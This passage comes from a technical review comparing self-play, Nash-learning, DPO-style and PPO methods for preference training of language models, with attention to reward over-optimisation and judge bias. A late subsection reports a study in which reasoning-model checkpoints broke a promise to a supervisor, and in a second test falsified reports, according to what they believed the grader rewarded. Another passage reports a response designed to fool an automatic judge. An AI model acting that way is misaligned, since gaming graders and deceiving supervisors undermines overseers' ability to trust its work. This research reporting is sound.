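| Transitive: the trajectory with more true reward always wins | SAC | SPO matched or beat the reward model |
| Noisy: the same, with some labels flipped at random | SAC | Similar on some tasks, but SPO was noticeably worse on others |
| Non-Markovian: earn as much as possible, but stay under a limit in the last quarter | SAC | SPO consistently learned to do this, while the reward model often struggled |
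| Cyclic: three groups with conflicting preferences | PPO | SPO's average choices almost matched the Nash policy, while the reward-based policy typically settled on one option |

The transitive tasks should have suited a reward model, because a true reward existed for it to learn. SPO also used fewer comparisons on these tasks, 1 million against 2.5 million for the reward model. Most developers could not collect anywhere near even 1 million comparisons from people, so the result is most relevant when a program or another AI model supplies the labels.

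Noise is a more realistic problem for RLHF because human labellers often disagree. A reward model averages over many noisy labels, while SPO used each one directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might close this performance gap, since it would also average over the labels.

The non-Markovian result is probably weak evidence about language models. The reward model in that test scored each step separately and added up the scores, so it couldn't represent a rule that applied only to the last quarter. A language-model reward model scores the response as a whole, so it doesn't have this limitation.

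The cyclic task is the clearest success for the game-theoretic approach. If the three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, the Nash policy chooses the three options with those same probabilities. Swamy and colleagues had suggested that a reward model could also find the Nash policy on average if refitted often enough, but training became unstable when they updated it more often.

SPO's average behaviour over 50 million steps was successful, but its final policy was not necessarily so. The difference was clear in a second cyclic task, in which a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane. Each end position lost to positions slightly further round the circle, and the robot kept sweeping out full circles during training. Its average behaviour resembled the Nash policy, but stopping training at any one point would have produced a robot that favoured one direction.

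### Conversations between a teacher and a student

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) extended Nash learning to whole conversations. In their main task, one language model teaches a topic to another that plays a student. The student learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion, which the teacher doesn't know in advance. Gemini Ultra compared pairs of complete conversations, and the team fitted both a reward model and a preference model to such comparisons.

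The game-theoretic method, MTPO, trains the teacher on its win rate against conversations from its own current policy. A variant, MTPO-τ, instead compares against a mixture of the current and initial models, as Nash-MD does. Multi-turn RLHF maximises a fixed reward model's score. Both methods use the same policy gradient with a critic, but without PPO's clipping. The critic predicts one value per turn instead of one per token.

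The team also ran Nash-MD and RLHF on comparisons of single turns. In one version, the judge estimated how each possible turn would affect the conversation. In the other, the models finished both conversations before the judge chose between them.

| Game-theoretic method | Reward-based rival | Judge | Game-theoretic win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, turns judged directly | Single-turn RLHF | Flan-T5 XL | 37.2% |
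| Nash-MD, conversations finished first | Single-turn RLHF | Flan-T5 XL | 43.2% |
| MTPO | Multi-turn RLHF | Flan-T5 XL | 56.7% |
| MTPO-τ | Multi-turn RLHF | Flan-T5 XL | 58.8% |
| MTPO-τ, 770 million parameters | Multi-turn RLHF | Gemini Ultra | 71.2% |
| MTPO-τ, 3 billion parameters | Multi-turn RLHF | Gemini Ultra | 86.1% |

Game-theoretic training did better than reward-based training on whole conversations but worse on single turns. Lang and colleagues suggest that the single-turn judges were very inaccurate, and that Nash-MD moved further from the initial model than RLHF did in optimizing for its judge. If that is right, a Nash policy is only as good as the preference model that defines its game, and training toward the equilibrium of a bad preference model can do harm.

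The leads are largest when the judge is Gemini Ultra, which also labelled the training data. Lang and colleagues argue that this is the right judge because the aim was to match Gemini's preferences. For a chatbot meant to satisfy people, the smaller leads found with the separate judge are probably a better guide.

MTPO's developers attribute its lead over multi-turn RLHF partly to the lack of a true reward in the teaching task. Their second task, in which a car dealer tries to sell at the highest price, casts some doubt on this. They generated its preferences from the prices with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the preferences could not be cyclic, and a good enough reward model could have represented them perfectly.

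| Source of the training signal | Reward-based training | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| True prices | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Models learned from comparisons | 53.2 | 58.6 |

These are average rewards over five runs, with margins of error of 0.2 or 0.3. Reward-based training was slightly ahead with true prices and fell 5.4 points behind only when both methods relied on learned models. This is most likely because errors in the learned reward model did more harm than errors in the preference model. MTPO can therefore be useful even when preferences contain no cycles.

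### Online IPO against online DPO

Calandriello and colleagues (2024) showed in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that online IPO and self-play have the same expected gradient. They also proposed IPO-MD, which combines online IPO with the mixed opponent from Nash-MD. They tuned each algorithm separately, while Munos and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same settings for all their Nash methods. Munos and colleagues think this could explain some of the differences between the two studies' results.

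More recently, Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with online DPO, online IPO and their own method, Nash Prox, using the same 2-billion-parameter pairwise judge for all three. A separate 27-billion-parameter model then compared the results. Online IPO won 47.2% of its comparisons with online DPO, while Nash Prox won 53.4%, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. All three beat the supervised model at least 93% of the time.

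Online DPO doesn't aim for a Nash policy when preferences are cyclic, yet it narrowly beat a self-play method on the chat task. On a synthetic game that Tiapkin and colleagues built so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit the preferences, online DPO diverged and Nash Prox came closest to the Nash policy. Online DPO may have won on the chat task because cycles were too rare there to matter, or because average win rates against a few models don't reveal the weaknesses that a Nash policy is meant to remove.

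The language-model test excluded Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. For Nash-MD, most of that time would go to sampling from the mixed opponent. This makes Nash-MD, which did best in the summarisation study, one of the hardest methods to include in later comparisons.

### SPPO and REINFORCE++ with the same small judge

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses SPPO and REINFORCE++, a policy gradient method without a critic, as baselines for a new way of selecting training data. The researchers had no obvious reason to favour either baseline. Both methods used PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model from the original SPPO experiments. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, out of 10, and on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check.

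| Model | Method | Prompts | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Untrained | – | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| Mistral 7B | SPPO | 60,000 | 7.28 | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | REINFORCE++ | 10,000 | 7.35 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | – | 7.85 | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SPPO | 60,000 | 7.60 | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE++ | 10,000 | 7.70 | 59.1% |

"Untrained" here means the original instruction-tuned model without further preference training. REINFORCE++ scored slightly higher than SPPO in every case with a sixth of the prompts, but most of the gaps are small enough to be noise across four runs.

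Both methods also lowered MT-Bench scores, so this is a weak test of either one. Yao and colleagues used the same learning rate and low-rank adaptation settings for every method, and these settings may have suited neither one. PairRM also compares two responses instead of scoring one, so the REINFORCE++ run isn't typical of training on an ordinary reward model. The experiment mainly shows that SPPO has no large advantage that persists when the training settings change.

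### The baselines in self-play studies

The table lists the closest rival to self-play in seven studies, who ran it, and whether both sides learned from the same judge.

| Study | Closest rival | Who ran and tuned the rival | Training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Policy gradient on a reward model | The same team, with five KL strengths | Separate models fitted to the same human labels |
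| Swamy and colleagues | SAC or PPO on a reward model that keeps learning | The same team, with extensive sweeps | Same source of comparisons |
| Lang and colleagues | Policy gradient with a critic, on a reward model | The same team | Separate models fitted to AI preferences |
| Wu and colleagues (SPPO) | Iterative DPO | The same team, plus a public model from Snorkel | Same preference model |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Online DPO | The same team | Same preference model |
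| *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* | XPO, a version of online DPO | The same team, with one setting reported | Same reward model |
| Yao and colleagues | REINFORCE++ | A team testing a different method, with one recipe for everything | Same preference model |

Only Swamy and colleagues ran PPO, and only on a task with three options. Three of the other studies compared self-play with some form of policy gradient on a language model, and the remaining three used a method related to DPO instead. A claim that self-play "beats RLHF" usually means it beat one of these substitutes for PPO.

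Leaving out PPO isn't necessarily unfair, since algorithms without a critic often do as well on chat tasks. Tuning is a bigger concern, because in six of the seven studies the team that proposed the self-play method also tuned its rival. Xu and colleagues found that configuration changes alone could turn PPO from harmful to useful on programming problems. Self-play methods may be just as sensitive, judging by the weak SPPO run that Tsai and colleagues used as a baseline when they reimplemented Rosset and colleagues' DNO.

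### Gains without preference cycles

The experiments with ENPO show how a self-play method can win for reasons unrelated to preference cycles. The language-model version started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each of three rounds. An ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the responses, and its scores determined which ones won.

Comparisons derived from scores can't form a cycle, so without a KL penalty, the Nash policy is the policy that maximises the reward. The same is true of practical DNO. Any gain over reward-based training in such an experiment has to come from the update rule, the data or the use of a win rate instead of an unbounded score.

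| Method | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, largest step size | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| ENPO (practical version), largest step size | 47.9% | 55.1% |

INPO beat XPO by 5 points on AlpacaEval, but INPO's score varied by 19 points with the step size. The paper reports four step sizes for each of the two Nash methods and only one setting for XPO, so unequal tuning could account for much of the difference. The data also differed, because XPO drew half its candidate responses from the reference model, while INPO drew all of them from the current policy. ENPO adds a stabilising term to the update rule, which probably explains why it still worked at a step size that made INPO worse than the starting model.

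The win-rate objective could also help when preferences contain no cycles, because it limits the effect of an extreme score. In the game with a KL penalty, the Nash policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(win rate/τ) and normalizes the results. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the judge can change the log ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most 1/τ, or 125 at the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used. Reward-based training has no such limit. If a reward model scores a response 100 points too high, the log ratio changes by 100/β, or 2,000 at the β of 0.05 they used for RLHF.

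A developer doesn't need self-play for this protection, since clipping the reward or passing it through a bounded function would also limit the damage. A useful experiment would therefore include a third arm that uses the same reward model and policy gradient as the RLHF baseline but converts the scores into win rates within each group of responses. If that arm matched self-play, the bounded objective would explain the gain. To test whether handling preference cycles helps, researchers would need a pairwise judge and prompts on which its preferences reliably form cycles.

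## Whether each method exploits its judge

Bounding the reward limits the damage from one very wrong score, but a policy can also exploit many small errors. Every training judge only approximates human preferences, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce whatever the judge overrates. The training score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

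### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the measure of true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher score, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and recorded the gold score throughout.

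The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, they found that these curves fitted well:

PPO: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Best-of-N: R(d) = d (a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and the starting policy scores zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

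Take a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are illustrative values, in the PPO formula.

| KL divergence | 4 | 9 | 20 | 49 | 100 | 148 | 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.55 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.78 |

The policy performs best at a KL divergence of about 20. By 148 it has lost everything it gained, and after that it is worse than the model it started from. Larger proxy reward models had a lower b and about the same a. In this example, lowering b to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 41 and raises the maximum gain to 2.24.

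Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in gold score to text unlike the proxy's training data, where patterns that used to indicate quality no longer do. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 candidates. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score.

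PPO runs with different KL penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels looks more promising. If a developer does this halfway through the run that ends at d = 10, the formula predicts a final score of 3.56 instead of 0.79, because each half stops close to the peak. This assumes that a and b stay the same for the new reward model and that the distances of the two halves add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

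"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found, as Stiennon and colleagues had, that PPO moved further from the reference model in KL divergence than best-of-N did for a similar amount of optimisation. So a DPO or self-play policy that stays closer to the reference model than a PPO policy hasn't necessarily exploited its judge less.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to see how much additional data helps. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would therefore raise the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 units. In their experiments, the peak gold score followed √log M closely from 600 to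 300,000 comparisons, although plain log M often fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, but didn't train any policies.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a different loss) at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

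With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, the policy often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in d did about as well. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. This supports the earlier argument that a fixed target for the gap controls the KL divergence better.

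The decline probably happens because DPO's loss can reach its minimum while most of the probability goes to a response outside the data, a weakness Xu and colleagues pointed out. In a toy task, all three losses shifted probability to sequences outside the data. Adding a length penalty to DPO didn't eliminate the decline, so the policies weren't only exploiting a preference for long answers.

This is also hard to notice during training. Ranking accuracy was again a poor guide to a policy's win rate, and so was training loss when Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size. A developer has to sample from several checkpoints and judge the responses.

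Their study had no PPO runs, so it doesn't show whether DPO deteriorates sooner than PPO. *Ultra-DPO* gives some reason to think it does, since DPO's win rate peaked there while GRPO's was still rising.

### Self-play over more rounds

Self-play replaces the opponent in each round but usually keeps the same judge, so a systematic mistake by the judge pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Munos and colleagues suspected that their best-response policy, which performed poorly, was exploiting its judge, and plain self-play's lead over RLHF disappeared when an outside judge compared the two.

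In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran SPPO on Mistral 7B for nine rounds instead of the usual three, with PairRM as the judge. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 29.2% in the third round and then declined. SPPO's loss refers only to the previous round's policy, so nothing stops the policy from drifting further from the original model each round. RSPO adds a penalty for distance from the original model. The table shows the published SPPO result and three versions of RSPO, all after three rounds. Self-BLEU measures how much a policy's responses overlap with one another, so a lower figure means more variety.

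| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

Reverse KL, the usual penalty, averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. In these runs, a stronger forward penalty shortened the responses, while the reverse penalty raised the raw win rate most. Reverse KL alone worked best for the other two base models, raising Llama 3 8B from 38.8% to 43.7% and Gemma 2 2B from 50.5% to 51.8%.

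Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty was no better than stopping early. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, no round of SPPO came within six points of the best regularised policy, so stopping early wouldn't have been enough. But they tuned the penalty for each base model and left SPPO at its default settings, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

Over-optimisation is only a hypothesis for SPPO's decline. The evidence would be stronger if PairRM's ratings of SPPO's outputs kept improving while the AlpacaEval score fell. Iterative DPO also declined in its third round with the same judge, so the problem isn't unique to self-play.

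The RSPO comparison includes self-play and direct methods but not PPO, while Gao and colleagues tested PPO but neither of the others. We therefore can't tell from these results which family exploits its judge most. A good test would be to train policies with all three against the same proxy and plot their gold scores throughout training.

### Policies that respond to beliefs about the grader

A policy can over-optimise without representing its judge. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a related tendency, in which a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards.

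One experiment used checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

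| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The team found a similar pattern in a second test, about falsifying reports. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also followed the grader more often on neutral matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the training run.

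This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but much weaker evidence about preference training. The run focused on capabilities, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They didn't compare PPO on a human-preference reward model with DPO or self-play. In principle, any method that reinforces what a judge approves of could have the same effect, so dropping PPO wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

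### Judges related to the training data

Over-optimisation is harder to manage because final evaluations don't reliably catch it. Most chat comparisons use another language model as the final judge, and that model may favour the same kinds of responses as the one that produced the training data.

Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) measured this bias by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against one another. For each pair of teachers, they calculated how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under both, as a percentage of that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' percentages. If each student won 60% of the time under its own teacher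 and 40% under the other, its average would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

The table gives the average over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A bias this large could easily reverse a close comparison. The near-zero score in the last row doesn't rule out bias, because two judges with the same biases would also produce it. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the judge might therefore leave much of the bias in place.

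Tsai and colleagues summarise the study as finding a bias of about 24% when the judge and the data generator are the same model, and 3–9% when they only belong to the same family. Training on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels and testing with GPT-4 Turbo resembles the second case. However, the students in the table imitated their teachers' text, whereas preference methods often train models on a judge's verdicts, so the bias could be quite different in size.

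A judge can also fail completely. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who tested a "null model" that gives the same response to every prompt. With a response designed to fool the judge, it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than the 83.1% scored by the online DPO policy that Lanchantin and colleagues trained. Ordinary training may never find such a response, but the result shows that a very high score doesn't require a useful answer, even after the correction for length.

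### Which reported wins weaken most

Wins are most doubtful when the training judge, or a closely related model, also grades the final test. Examples include the DNO results from Tsai and colleagues and MTPO's large lead under Gemini Ultra. For EGPO, Zhou and colleagues report win rates under the "ground truth preference". This is a sensible way to check whether an algorithm solves its game, but it provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the responses.

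Using the same training judge for both methods makes a comparison fairer, but the method that optimises harder may still win partly by exploiting that judge more, especially if the same judge also decides the final result. Comparing single checkpoints adds uncertainty, because one policy may be near its peak and the other well past it.

These doubts affect self-play most, because nearly all the evidence for it on language models comes from other models' judgments. PPO's helpfulness lead on SafeRLHF has a similar weakness, since models from the dataset's developers graded the responses. PPO's gains on programming problems are much less open to doubt, because test cases determined whether each program worked. Human raters preferred PPO to offline DPO on HH-RLHF, and online DPO to RLHF in the study by Guo and colleagues. These results also avoid the biases of a model grader, although people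 have biases of their own.
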